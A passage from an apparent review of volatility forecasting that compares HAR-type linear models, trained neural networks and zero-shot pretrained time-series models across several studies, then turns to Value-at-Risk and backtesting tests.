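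## Studies in which linear models hold their own

Four recent studies found that machine learning forecast realized volatility little or no better than linear models. In two of them, neural networks did clearly worse than a HAR model fitted to logarithms. Christensen and colleagues had found the opposite with very similar networks.

In *Forecasting realized volatility: Does anything beat linear models?*, Branco, Rubesam and Zevallos (2024) studied ten stock indices from 2000 to 2021, using other predictors as well as past volatility. According to Brini's summary, they concluded that simple linear models are difficult to beat after correcting for multiple testing. The ten indices provide less evidence than ten independent tests would, since stock markets around the world became volatile together in 2008 and 2020.

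### Does HAR need refitting every day?

Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, argue that machine learning often wins because researchers fit HAR badly. They varied how many past days HAR was fitted on and how often it was refitted, trying many combinations on 1,445 US stocks from 2016 to 2021. Windows of about two and a half to four years worked best. They report that refitting less often than daily raised the error substantially, even at intervals of two or five days.

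Audrino and Chassot then fixed the window at 630 days, refitted HAR daily and compared it with machine-learning models on 460 days from January 2022 to late 2023. Their HAR forecasts the logarithm of realized variance, so it is a form of Log-HAR. The machine-learning models could use the last 100 daily values instead of HAR's three averages. They were trained on data from 2016–2020, had their settings chosen on data from 2021 and were never refitted. The table shows the results without the VIX as an extra input. The lasso is a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and weighted least squares gives some days more influence on the fit than others.

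| Model | Mean squared error of log variance | Mean QLIKE | Median QLIKE | Share of stocks with model in the MCS, QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, ordinary least squares | 0.425 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 22% |
| HAR, weighted least squares | 0.432 | 0.314 | 0.240 | 73% |
| Lasso | 0.432 | 0.341 | 0.266 | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.451 | 0.350 | 0.270 | 25% |
| Boosted trees | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.274 | 23% |
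| Feedforward network | 0.559 | 0.477 | 0.310 | 15% |

The network's squared error was 32% higher than the ordinary HAR's, and its mean QLIKE was 43% higher. Its median QLIKE was only 24% higher, so very poor forecasts for a minority of stocks account for part of the gap. Adding the VIX lowered the network's median QLIKE to 0.294 but raised the mean to 0.571, so some of the networks must have produced very poor forecasts.

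Overfitting or poor tuning seems a more likely explanation for the network's result than the age of its weights. HAR was re-estimated every morning, while the network's weights were almost three years old by the end of the test. But the lasso had the same 100 inputs and the same fixed training period as the network, and its average losses were only about 2% above those of the ordinary HAR. Old weights can therefore explain the network's result only if they lose accuracy much faster in a network than in a linear model.

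The lasso result also undermines Audrino and Chassot's main argument, because daily refitting can't be essential if a linear model that went two years without refitting was only 2% worse. Brini found that refitting Log-HAR every 22 days instead of every day raised its QLIKE by 1.1% at a one-day horizon, 2.5% at a week and 0.5% at a month. The loss of accuracy should be small, because moving a 630-day window forward by five days replaces less than 1% of the data and hardly changes the coefficients. The large loss that Audrino and Chassot report would make more sense if their procedure also held the inputs fixed between refits, so that some "next-day" forecasts were really for several days ahead. This is speculation, but stale coefficients alone are unlikely to be the cause.

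Poor fitting could have hurt HAR in some earlier work. Zhang and colleagues, for example, refitted it only every 250 days. But Christensen and colleagues refitted it daily and still found that networks beat it.

The networks were not refitted because it would have taken too long. Tuning and fitting a network for one stock took about 25 seconds, so repeating this on all 460 test days for 1,445 stocks would have taken roughly 190 days on the same machine. All 460 HAR refits took less than two seconds per stock. Refitting the networks monthly, however, would have taken only about nine days and made the comparison much fairer.

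Small differences in QLIKE can be misleading, as the two versions of HAR illustrate. Weighted least squares lowered the mean QLIKE by 6% but raised the squared error of the logarithm by 2%. Audrino and Chassot convert a log forecast back to a variance by taking its exponential, without correcting for the spread of the errors. For the median stock, this makes the variance forecast about 16% too low if the errors are normal. A fitting method that produces higher forecasts would then have a lower QLIKE even if it followed volatility no better. The missing correction affects the network slightly more than HAR, because the network's errors are larger.

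### Models with regimes and long memory

A network may beat HAR by capturing a pattern that a more specialized formula could also capture. Kilic, at the Federal Reserve, therefore added several such formulas to the comparison, including the long-memory model ARFIMA, two threshold versions of HAR, and Markov-switching HAR. The threshold versions change their coefficients, either abruptly or gradually, when an observed variable passes a certain level. Markov-switching HAR assumes that the market moves between two hidden states, each with its own intercept and its own weight on the latest day's volatility. It averages the two states' forecasts, weighted by the estimated probability of each state.

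The main test covers the S&P 500, with data starting in 1996 and forecasts from 2006 to 2025. Kilic refitted every model once a year. The table shows the mean squared error of the volatility forecasts, in squared percent, for models that used all earlier data and only past volatility as a predictor.

| Model | One day | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.093 | 0.167 | 0.246 |
| Markov-switching HAR | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
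| ARFIMA | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Boosted trees | 0.102 | 0.183 | 0.276 |
| Feedforward network | 0.093 | 0.164 | 0.261 |
| LSTM | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.270 |

Kilic concludes that formulas designed for regimes and long memory are more useful than general flexibility, with regimes mattering most at one day and long memory at one month. The results behind this conclusion are hard to believe because ARFIMA's error is the same at all three horizons, although volatility is much harder to forecast for next month than for tomorrow. This would happen if ARFIMA had forecast each day from the day before, whatever the stated horizon. Brini tested ARFIMA on the same 40 shares that Kilic uses in a second test, and its squared error was twice as large at one month as at one day. At one month, its squared error was only 3% lower than Log-HAR's, and its QLIKE was 10% higher.

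The Markov-switching result is also suspiciously good. The model's one-day error is 45% below HAR's, and even its one-week error is lower than HAR's one-day error. Kilic weights the two states by their "filtered" probabilities, which are normally updated after the outcome is observed. Here that outcome would be the volatility being forecast, so the forecasts could have used the value they were meant to predict. Kilic states that they use only information available at the time, so this may not have happened. But until somebody reproduces these gains, they are weak evidence for either formula.

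These doubts don't affect the comparison between the networks and ordinary HAR, a regression with four coefficients. Even with up to 29 years of training data, neither network did better than HAR overall on the S&P 500. The feedforward network's error was the same as HAR's at one day, 2% lower at one week and 6% higher at one month. The LSTM's error was 7% to 11% higher than HAR's at all three horizons.

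For the 40 individual shares, all models could also use other predictors, such as the VIX and changes in trading volume. With five-year training windows, the feedforward network's squared error for the median share was 8% above HAR's when forecasting one day ahead, 11% above at one week and 12% above at one month. The best of the five machine-learning models had a lower squared error than HAR for only 9 of the 40 shares at one day, 3 at one week and 18 at one month. Of those 18 differences, only 3 were statistically significant.

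The extra predictors also led to a misleading win for a neural network on the S&P 500. For one-month forecasts, with all earlier data used for training, they raised HAR's error from 0.246 to 0.384. A gated recurrent network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, had an error of 0.270 with the same predictors, 30% below HAR's. But that was still higher than HAR's error with its usual three inputs alone.

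### A rebuilt version of the winning networks

Brini's study is the most direct challenge to Christensen and colleagues, because Brini copied their feedforward networks. The study is mainly about pretrained models but also includes networks trained on each asset's own history. The data come from VOLARE, an archive of realized measures that Cipollini and colleagues calculated with the same method for every asset. Brini's data on the 40 US shares run from January 2015 to January 2026, and the data on currencies and futures start in September 2009. Kilic's 40 shares also come from VOLARE, so the two studies' results for shares are not independent. Both studies exclude companies without a full trading history since 2015, which favors large and successful firms.

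The feedforward networks had the same four designs as the originals, with 2 to 30 hidden units, and Brini likewise averaged the ten best of 100 training runs. The copies may differ from the originals in how they use dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units during training to limit overfitting. Christensen and colleagues report a dropout value of 0.8, which Brini took to mean that each unit had an 80% chance of staying on.

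The feedforward network and a set of boosted trees received the same three inputs as Log-HAR. An LSTM received the last 22 daily values, from which those inputs are calculated. Brini trained each model on the 1,000 days before the forecast, refitted it every 22 trading days and chose its settings once a year. The table shows the average QLIKE loss ratio against Log-HAR and, in brackets, the number of the 50 assets on which the model beat Log-HAR.

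| Model | One day | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.047 (5) | 1.224 (0) | 1.196 (1) |
| Feedforward network | 1.142 (0) | 1.215 (0) | 1.203 (0) |
| Boosted trees | 1.171 (0) | 1.367 (0) | 1.274 (0) |

Part of the gap at the longer horizons comes from how the models make their forecasts. Log-HAR forecasts one day ahead and feeds the result back into its equation until it reaches the target day, while the other models forecast the target day directly. To measure the effect of this difference, Brini fitted a plain linear regression on eight assets in the same way as the networks. Its QLIKE was 0.5% above Log-HAR's at one day, 6% at one week and 14% at one month. On those assets, the networks and trees were 28% to 54% worse than Log-HAR at one month, so direct forecasting accounts for at most half of their gap.

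Brini then asked whether the networks forecast the wrong level of volatility or failed to follow its movements. On average, their level was at least as close to the outcomes as Log-HAR's. But the errors of the feedforward network's log forecasts had a standard deviation 5.5% larger than Log-HAR's at one day, and for the LSTM the figure was 1.4%. These differences look small, but QLIKE magnifies them. If $u$ is the logarithm of realized variance divided by forecast variance, then

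$$\text{QLIKE} = e^{u} - u - 1 \approx \frac{u^2}{2}$$

for small errors. When the level is right, QLIKE therefore grows roughly with the square of the spread, and $1.055^2$ is 1.11. After Brini rescaled every model's forecasts using its own past errors, the feedforward network's loss ratio was indeed 1.106. Most of its original 14% gap thus came from following daily movements less closely, which a simple adjustment of the level can't repair.

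Brini also scored the networks by the MSE of realized variance, the loss that Christensen and colleagues used, so that the two studies' results could be compared. One day ahead, the feedforward network and the LSTM had an MSE 15% to 23% above Log-HAR's. One month ahead, they were within about 1% of Log-HAR's MSE. In Christensen and colleagues' study, which tested very similar networks, the best one with the same three inputs had an MSE 4% below Log-HAR's at one day.

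### Why the studies disagree

At the one-day horizon, both of Brini's networks would have beaten a HAR fitted to raw variance, which had a QLIKE ratio of 1.187 against Log-HAR. The choice of benchmark can't explain why the two studies disagree on MSE, though, because both compared their networks with Log-HAR.

A shorter training sample may have contributed to Brini's result, but it isn't enough to explain it alone. Brini's networks had 1,000 training days, while the original networks had almost 3,000 in the main test, and extra data should help a network more than Log-HAR. But the original study also tested networks with 1,000 training days, and Brini notes that their MSE was between 5% below and 1% above Log-HAR's, nowhere near 15% above. The original networks also did worse with 2,000 days than with 1,000, and Kilic's network matched HAR but didn't beat it, even with a decade or more of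 data.

Brini's own networks have yet to be tested with a longer training period. VOLARE has more than 4,000 days of data for the currencies and futures, enough to copy the original training and validation periods and leave over 800 days for testing.

The networks that beat Log-HAR went more than three years without refitting, while those that lost to it in Brini's test were refitted at least about once a month. If infrequent refitting hurts a network, Brini's networks should have had the advantage. Kilic also compared yearly with quarterly refitting on the S&P 500, and the ranking of the networks against the best models hardly changed. Infrequent refitting could still have hurt the networks in Audrino and Chassot's test, where it coincided with the end of the pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates.

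Brini's results give little support to a related explanation, the number of training passes. The LSTM normally stopped training after 20 passes through the data without improvement. When Brini allowed 100, as Christensen and colleagues had done, it trained up to 2.8 times as long, but its loss ratios changed by at most 0.025 and rose at two of the three horizons.

Extra predictors might explain part of the disagreement, because networks might be better than linear models at combining many inputs, and Brini's networks had only past volatility. They can't explain the disagreement at the one-day horizon, where the original study's networks beat Log-HAR even with only HAR's three inputs. They may matter more at longer horizons, where they made a large difference in the original study.

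The studies that favor linear models have only partly tested this. Audrino and Chassot added the VIX, which improved HAR slightly and had mixed effects on the network. Kilic added a broad set of financial and economic variables. With them, the feedforward network's error in one-day S&P 500 forecasts was 5% below HAR's when the models were trained on ten-year windows, but 48% above it when they were trained on all earlier data, so the effect varied greatly with the training window. Neither study used the volatility implied by a company's own options or the dates of its earnings announcements. Implied volatility was among the most influential predictors in the original study, and a network could plausibly learn that an announcement matters more for some companies or in some markets, a possibility that Brini, Kilic, and Audrino and Chassot leave open.

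Christensen and colleagues trained their networks on realized variance, while Brini used the logarithm of volatility. Squared error on raw variance gives turbulent days most of the weight, whereas training on logarithms gives a 20% error the same weight on a calm day as in a crisis. A network trained on logarithms could therefore forecast ordinary days well and still do badly under the original study's loss.

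Brini did not test this difference, but Kilic ran a similar experiment on the S&P 500, forecasting volatility and then its logarithm. At one day, with extra predictors and ten-year windows, switching to the logarithm took the feedforward network from 5% better than HAR to 5% worse, and the LSTM from 16% worse to 4% worse. Changing the target can therefore shift a network's performance relative to HAR by roughly ten percentage points in either direction, a large part of the gap to be explained. Moving from logarithms to raw variance is a bigger change than moving to volatility and might have a bigger effect. Of the untested differences, this one looks the most likely to matter.

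The logarithmic target can't fully explain why the networks lost. Log-HAR was also fitted to logarithms, so it had the same disadvantage under the MSE of variance. The networks also lost under QLIKE, which doesn't give extra weight to turbulent days. At most, the target could explain why this disadvantage hurt Brini's networks more than it hurt a linear model.

In Brini's one-day test, the networks lost to Log-HAR under both MSE and QLIKE. At one month, they were about level with Log-HAR under MSE but 20% worse under QLIKE. A few extreme days dominate MSE, and no model can foresee them a month ahead, so differences between models on all other days barely affect the MSE comparison. In VOLARE, the kurtosis figures for gold and crude oil imply that a single day accounts for over 90% of the variation in gold's realized variance since 2009, and over 80% of crude oil's. Christensen and colleagues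 reported no QLIKE results, so nobody knows whether their networks' wins at longer horizons would hold under QLIKE.

The two studies also define a monthly forecast differently. Christensen and colleagues forecast average variance over the coming month, while Brini's networks forecast volatility on the single day 22 trading days ahead. Slow-moving predictors may help more with an average, which smooths out isolated spikes. Brini repeated the main comparison with an averaged target and reached the same conclusions, but that check covered only the pretrained and econometric models, not the trained networks.

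Most of the companies in the original study are also among Brini's 40 shares, but the test periods don't overlap. The original test ran from August 2014 to December 2017, and Brini's test on shares began around the start of 2019. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, Brini's networks had been trained only on the previous four years, which contained nothing comparable. Such a crisis is a particular problem for boosted trees, because their forecasts combine averages of past outcomes and can't rise far above anything in the training data. The networks in the original study, by contrast, were trained on data that included 2008 and then tested in much calmer markets.

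There is evidence against this explanation. In the original study's version with 1,000 training days, the networks forecast volatility during the 2008 crisis without having trained on it, and still did about as well as Log-HAR or better. Running the original design unchanged on data from 2018 onward would settle whether the years matter, but apparently nobody has done so.

### What each side can still argue

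Brini, Kilic, and Audrino and Chassot all trained a separate network for each asset, so they did not test what is arguably the most promising design. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by training one network on many shares, and Kilic suggests this as a topic for future research. Audrino and Chassot tried pooling assets only for HAR, where it raised the mean QLIKE loss by 4% to 5%. That result may be weak evidence about networks, since HAR has only four coefficients and so has less need of extra data.

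Supporters of linear models can answer that the networks' one-day gains over Log-HAR were small and fragile even in the original study. Log-HAR has almost nothing to tune, while the networks need the right target, window, architecture and number of training runs to gain 2% to 4%. Brini's results show that getting one of those choices wrong can easily lose more than that.

For next-day forecasts from past volatility alone, the evidence currently favors linear models. Log-HAR beat the feedforward network on all 50 of Brini's assets and the LSTM on 45. The assets included currencies and commodities that the original study did not cover. The evidence for linear models is weaker for forecasts over a week or a month that use company-specific predictors, because none of the four studies repeated the conditions under which the networks had their largest gains.

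## Pretrained forecasting models applied without fitting

A neural network trained on one asset has only a few thousand noisy days of data to learn from. Time series foundation models avoid this limit because their developers pretrain them on a huge collection of series, most of them unrelated to finance. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, describes how such a model forecasts a new series from its recent history without changing the model's weights. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

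Pretrained models work well without fitting in other fields. The same review cites GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, on which three zero-shot models each had a lower loss than every statistical and neural baseline listed. Volatility is a harder test because the models are compared with Log-HAR, which suits this kind of series unusually well.

### From a history to a forecast

Language models split text into small units called tokens. The original version of Chronos, Amazon's forecasting model, turned numbers into tokens by assigning each value to one of 4,094 bins. Most newer models instead cut the history into patches of consecutive values. If a patch holds 32 days, a 512-day history becomes 16 patches. The model typically rescales the series first, so that a volatility of 1% and an electricity load of 500 megawatts end up on a similar scale, and then multiplies each patch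 by a learned matrix to turn it into a token, which is a list of numbers.

A transformer combines the tokens through attention. To forecast from the latest token, it gives every patch $j$ a weight $a_j$ and adds up the results:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}, \qquad z = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $q$ is a learned linear function of the latest token, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are learned linear functions of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of $k_j$. The weights are positive and add up to one. HAR also forecasts from a weighted combination of past values, but its weights stay the same until someone refits it. Attention weights depend on the history, so an earlier crisis can get more weight when the latest patch resembles a crisis. After several such layers, a final layer converts the result into a forecast.

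Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), a model from IBM, has no attention and mixes the patches with ordinary feedforward layers.

### Why electricity and web traffic might help

The training data come from fields such as weather, energy, retail and transport. According to Brini, measurements from computer systems make up 43% of the 2.36 trillion data points used to train Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, and Wikipedia page views make up most of the training data for the first version of Google's TimesFM. Among models whose developers document the data well enough to allow a count, finance and economics series make up at most 0.09% of the data, except in Sundial, where the share is about 1%.

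Many of these series, like volatility, are persistent but eventually return to a normal level. Forecasting such a series requires estimating how quickly it returns, and other series can help with that. Suppose a fraction $\varphi$ of any gap from the mean remains after one day, and that $\varphi$ is typically 0.80 across the training series, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For a new series, the estimate of $\varphi$ from its own history is 0.90. With 50 days of history, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, and the best compromise between it and the typical value is 0.86. With 1,000 days, the standard error is 0.014 and the compromise is 0.897, so the other series barely change the estimate.

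Some theorists interpret a pretrained network's behavior as implicit Bayesian inference of this kind, though the network does not perform the calculation explicitly. The example suggests that pretraining should help most when the history is short, and Brini's results with shorter histories fit this. One day ahead, a TTM version that uses only 90 days had an average QLIKE of 0.192, compared with 0.190 for the 512-day version and 0.194 for a Log-HAR fitted to 1,000 days. At one month, the 90-day version was clearly worse than both.

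One reason for doubt is that *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a benchmark study outside finance, found the largest gains on series with seasonal patterns, which are weak in daily volatility. The kind of training data also matters. An earlier release of TTM, pretrained on a smaller collection of minute-to-hourly series with no daily ones, lost to Log-HAR at every horizon.

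### TimesFM on 21 share indices

Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, tested TimesFM 2.0 on 21 share indices from 2000 to 2021. They used the model to forecast realized variance one day ahead from the last 64, 128 or 512 days of data. They also fine-tuned it separately for each index, which means they continued its training on that index's data. They did this first on the first half of the data and then twice more as the test moved forward, and re-estimated the econometric models on the same schedule. The table shows average losses over the 21 indices.

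| Model | QLIKE | MSE (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.201 | 1.18 |
| Log-HAR | 0.205 | 1.29 |
| ARFIMA, fitted to logarithms | 0.204 | 1.32 |
| Realized GARCH | 0.533 | 8.04 |
| TimesFM, 64 days, not adapted | 0.209 | 1.24 |
| TimesFM, 512 days, not adapted | 0.193 | 1.23 |
| TimesFM, 64 days, fine-tuned | 0.199 | 1.26 |
| TimesFM, 512 days, fine-tuned | 0.195 | 1.24 |
| TimesFM, 64 days, fine-tuned on logarithms | 0.208 | 1.15 |

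The averages reported by Goel and colleagues don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning is essential. The unadapted model with 512 days of history had the lowest QLIKE, 4% below HAR's, and fine-tuning raised it slightly. Fine-tuning on logarithms with 64 days of history gave the lowest MSE but a higher QLIKE than HAR's. Another fine-tuned version, with 128 days of history, had an average QLIKE of 0.910, probably inflated by a few forecasts close to zero. None of the 12 TimesFM versions beat HAR under both losses.

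The unadapted 512-day model did beat Log-HAR under both. However, Log-HAR had much lower absolute and percentage errors than HAR but a higher MSE, as would be expected if its forecasts were too low after conversion from logarithms. Proper conversion might have reduced the 512-day model's lead over Log-HAR.

Realized GARCH's average MSE was almost seven times HAR's, but one index probably accounts for most of that average. The one-sided test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.16, which is almost exactly what a single extreme value among the 21 indices would produce.

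The other significance tests are also weak evidence, because Goel and colleagues applied them to the 21 indices' average losses instead of the daily losses. This wrongly treats the indices as independent experiments. Even under that assumption, the QLIKE advantage of the 512-day versions over the econometric models was significant only at the 10% level.

### Nine pretrained models against Log-HAR

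Brini's comparison is broader and uses daily losses for its tests. He applied nine pretrained models, without fitting, to the same 50 assets on which his trained networks had done worse than Log-HAR. He compared them with eight econometric models: HAR, Log-HAR, HAR-J, HAR-RS, HARQ, ARFIMA, its short-memory counterpart ARMA, and the multiplicative error model (MEM). The pretrained models received the last 1,000 days of realized volatility, except TTM, which accepts at most 512. The table gives average ratios of the models' QLIKE losses to Log-HAR's.

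| Model | Parameters | One day | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | under 1 million | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 200 million | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 128 million | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai-MoE | 117 million | 1.025 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11 million | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 48 million | 1.057 | 1.092 | 1.180 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 205 million | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
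| Toto | 151 million | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 2.5 million | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| MEM | 3 | 1.016 | 1.043 | 1.134 |

Only TTM, the smallest of the nine models, beat Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1.1% to 1.6%. Model size did not predict accuracy, and the differences among the pretrained models were far larger than TTM's lead. On average, the nine models' one-day forecast loss was about 10% higher than Log-HAR's.

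The model confidence set included TTM for all 50 assets at every horizon. But it also included Log-HAR for 94% to 100% of them, so for most assets the results don't establish which is more accurate. Chronos-Bolt was in the set for only 6% of assets at the one-day horizon.

Pretraining seems to make up for the short history of a single asset. Five of the nine pretrained models had a lower one-day loss than the best network Brini trained from scratch, an LSTM with a ratio of 1.047. As far as Brini knew, those five had not been trained on volatility.

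Brini left out plain GARCH(1,1) because the comparison covered only models that forecast realized volatility directly. The most similar model included was the MEM, which applies the GARCH recursion to realized volatility. TTM's average loss ratio was 3% lower than the MEM's at one day, 5% lower at one week and 13% lower at one month. TTM would probably beat plain GARCH(1,1) by more, but mainly because it uses intraday data. A test on equal terms would give the pretrained model only daily returns, which neither Brini nor Goel and colleagues tried.

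### How much of TTM's lead is a matter of level

Brini's models forecast volatility, and he squared each forecast to get a variance. Squaring an average volatility gives too low a variance, since

$$E(\sigma^2) = (E\sigma)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\sigma)$$

All 17 models therefore underestimated variance, but by different amounts. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the ratio of realized to forecast variance averaged 1.125 for Log-HAR and 1.052 for TTM.

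The cost of this error is easy to calculate. Let $L$ be the average ratio. Multiplying every forecast by a constant $k$ changes the average QLIKE by $L/k - L + \ln k$, which is lowest at $k = L$. The possible saving is therefore

$$L - 1 - \ln L$$

This is 0.0072 for Log-HAR, or 3.7% of its average loss, and 0.0013 for TTM, or 0.7%. The difference of 3 percentage points is about twice TTM's lead of 1.6%.

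Brini made two adjustments to check this. The first converts the log forecasts of Log-HAR, ARFIMA and ARMA directly into expected variances. The second rescales every model's forecasts by the average ratio over its last 250 forecasts. TTM's loss ratio to Log-HAR changed as follows:

| Adjustment | One day | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Log models converted to expected variance | 1.014 | 1.010 | 0.948 |
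| All models rescaled by past ratios | 1.016 | 1.016 | 0.982 |

TTM's daily and weekly lead disappears under both adjustments. Brini leaves the adjustments out of his main results because rescaling uses past outcomes, which a zero-shot forecast does not. That rule is reasonable for the pretrained models, but the first adjustment only converts Log-HAR's forecast into the quantity being scored, which anyone who wanted a variance from Log-HAR would do anyway. The adjusted comparison is therefore fairer for the next day and week.

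TTM's monthly lead is more solid, because the standard deviation of its log forecast errors was 2% smaller than Log-HAR's. That measure excludes any constant bias in the log forecasts, so TTM followed volatility slightly better. Its 5% lead after the first adjustment is misleading because the adjustment made Log-HAR's monthly forecasts worse.

After rescaling, TimesFM 2.5 had a one-day loss 2% below Log-HAR's and Moirai 2.0 had one 1.7% below, so some of the larger models had followed daily volatility well but at the wrong level. Using log volatility as the input also improved the one-day forecasts of seven of the nine models. With that input, Sundial's loss was 2.5% below Log-HAR's, and it beat Log-HAR on 47 of the 50 assets. But Brini cut Log-HAR's own loss by 2.4% just by rescaling it.

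The level also explains why some models won under MSE and lost under QLIKE. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.5 had a lower average MSE than Log-HAR at every horizon. At one month, their MSE was 3% to 5% lower, but their QLIKE ratios were 15% to 18% higher. Brini calculated MSE on volatility and QLIKE on variance. Volatility a month ahead is very uncertain, so squaring even a good forecast of average volatility gives a variance forecast that is much too low. For these models, realized variance was 56% to 61% above the squared forecast on average. Their lower MSE matters to someone who needs a volatility forecast, but it doesn't show that they forecast variance well.

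The training loss can matter a lot. TTM's developers trained its 180-day version on absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median. That version's one-day QLIKE was 0.227, well above those of the 90-day and 512-day versions.

### Averaging TTM with Log-HAR

A simple average of the TTM and Log-HAR forecasts had loss ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982 at the three horizons, slightly better than either model alone. The average was in the MCS for 98% to 100% of assets, and its one-day loss was significantly lower than Log-HAR's for 35 of the 50 assets.

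Two forecasts can improve each other even if their errors are very similar. Let the errors have standard deviations of 1 and $k$, with $k \geq 1$, and correlation $\rho$. The average has a lower MSE than the better forecast if

$$\frac{1 + k^2 + 2\rho k}{4} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho < \frac{3-k^2}{2k}$$

For the median asset at the one-day horizon, $k$ was 1.008 and $\rho$ was 0.973, just below the threshold of about 0.985, so averaging lowers the MSE by only 0.6%.

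Rescaling Log-HAR to correct its level works practically as well as averaging the two models' forecasts at the shorter horizons, with ratios of 0.976 at one day and 0.988 at one week. At one month, rescaling made Log-HAR 12% worse, so the average is the better choice. The main advantage of averaging is that forecasters don't have to know in advance which model will do better. The better model changed about seven times per asset over the test.

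### Could the models have trained on the test years?

In zero-shot tests, unlike ordinary out-of-sample tests, the model's training data may cover the test years, because developers released these models in 2024 and 2025. Such data could help a model forecast volatility in those years even if they include no volatility series. TimesFM 2.5, for instance, trained on Google search trends up to the end of 2022, a period that includes the pandemic crash. The objection applies to all of Goel and colleagues' results, because their data end in 2021, three years before the release of the model they tested.

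Brini argues that contamination is unlikely to explain his results. It should have helped many models, yet most lost to Log-HAR, and the only consistent winner has the least capacity to memorize. He also compared each model's losses before and after the date its weight file last changed, since its training data cannot extend past that date. To allow for changes in the market, he measured these losses relative to the average loss of HAR, ARFIMA, ARMA and the MEM, which he had fitted only to past data. If contamination had helped a model, its relative loss should rise after that date. He found no significant change in any of the 27 tests (nine models at three horizons).

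The check has limited power. For TimesFM 2.5, only 83 trading days follow the date, and the training data may actually end much earlier, in which case the check would count some clean days as suspect. TTM's loss ratios are also less reassuring than the tests. Relative to Log-HAR, they were 0.980, 0.988 and 0.983 before its date and 1.005, 0.997 and 1.030 in the 250 trading days after it. The change may well be due to chance or to the 2025 market. But on the only days that TTM certainly had not trained on, it had essentially no lead over Log-HAR.

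### Fine-tuning and models built for finance

Brini found that fine-tuning TTM and Sundial on volatility worsened their one-day forecasts and improved their one-month forecasts. The training data were realized volatilities of US stocks up to 2020, with 2021 used for validation and 2022 to January 2026 for testing. Training all of TTM's weights raised its loss ratio from 0.983 to 0.999 at one day and lowered it from 0.989 to 0.972 at one month. Training only Sundial's final layers had a similar effect. Most of these changes again came from the level of the forecasts.

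This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The fully fine-tuned TTM already had a 53% higher loss than the original on the 2021 validation data. Brini's procedure chose only among weights saved during fine-tuning, so it could not keep the original ones. A different training loss or a gentler procedure might work better.

Models can also be pretrained specifically on financial data. Brini mentions FinCast and Kronos, which was trained on price and volume records from more than 45 exchanges, but he tested neither. He also describes a 2025 study by Rahimikia and colleagues of daily stock returns in 94 countries, in which general-purpose models did worse than boosted trees, while models pretrained on financial data achieved substantial gains. Returns are much harder to predict than volatility, so this result may not hold for volatility. Brini suggests pretraining a model from scratch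 on financial data, using only what was available before each forecast, which would also remove the doubt about contamination.

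## What better forecasts are worth in risk management and investing

It is not obvious how much money a 3% lower forecast loss is worth, so researchers estimate its value mainly by using volatility forecasts to set limits on likely losses, or by simulating an investor who trades on them. Good models usually perform very similarly in both exercises.

### From a volatility forecast to Value-at-Risk

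Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a holding will exceed with a stated small probability, such as 5% or 1%, over a stated period. For one day, with an expected return of about zero, it is

$$\text{VaR} = -q\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the volatility forecast and $q$ is the 5% or 1% quantile of returns scaled to a variance of one. In the earlier GARCH example, the volatility forecast after a 3% move was 1.18%. If returns are normal, the 1% quantile is −2.33 and the VaR is 2.75%, so the owner of shares worth a million dollars has a 1% chance of losing more than 27,500 dollars the next day. With a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, the 1% VaR rises to 3.04%.

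A volatility forecast that is 10% too low makes VaR 10% too low. With normal returns, losses would then exceed the 1% VaR on 1.8% of days and the 5% VaR on 6.9%.

A GARCH model fitted with a t-distribution estimates tail thickness along with its other parameters, so it supplies both $\hat\sigma$ and $q$. A forecast of realized variance supplies only $\hat\sigma$, and usually only for trading hours. If a fifth of a share's variance comes from overnight price moves and the forecaster ignores it, losses exceed a 1% VaR on 1.9% of days, even when the forecast for the trading day is perfect.

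Filtered historical simulation can solve both problems. The forecaster divides each past daily return by the volatility forecast for that day, finds the 1% or 5% quantile of the results, and multiplies it by tomorrow's forecast to get the VaR. If the past returns include overnight price moves, the VaR covers them too. The method also cancels any constant proportional error in the forecasts, which caused many differences between models under QLIKE.

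### Counting and scoring the exceedances

Kupiec's test checks whether losses exceed VaR as often as they should. If they do so on $N$ of $T$ days, and $\hat p = N/T$ is the observed rate and $p$ the intended one, the statistic is

$$LR = 2\left[N\ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (T-N)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\right]$$

A value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level. The test is fairly lenient. With a 1% VaR and 1,000 days, a model passes with anywhere from 5 to 16 exceedances.

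A model can also have the right number of exceedances but have them clustered together. A VaR that never changes might be exceeded on 50 of 1,000 days, 40 of them in one crisis. Christoffersen's independence test checks for clustering by comparing the exceedance rate on days that follow an exceedance with the rate on other days. His conditional coverage test combines this test with Kupiec's.

Researchers rank models with a loss function whose average is lowest when the forecast equals the true quantile. For a 5% VaR, the penalty is 0.95 for each percentage point by which a loss exceeds VaR, and 0.05 for each point by which the return stays above the VaR limit.

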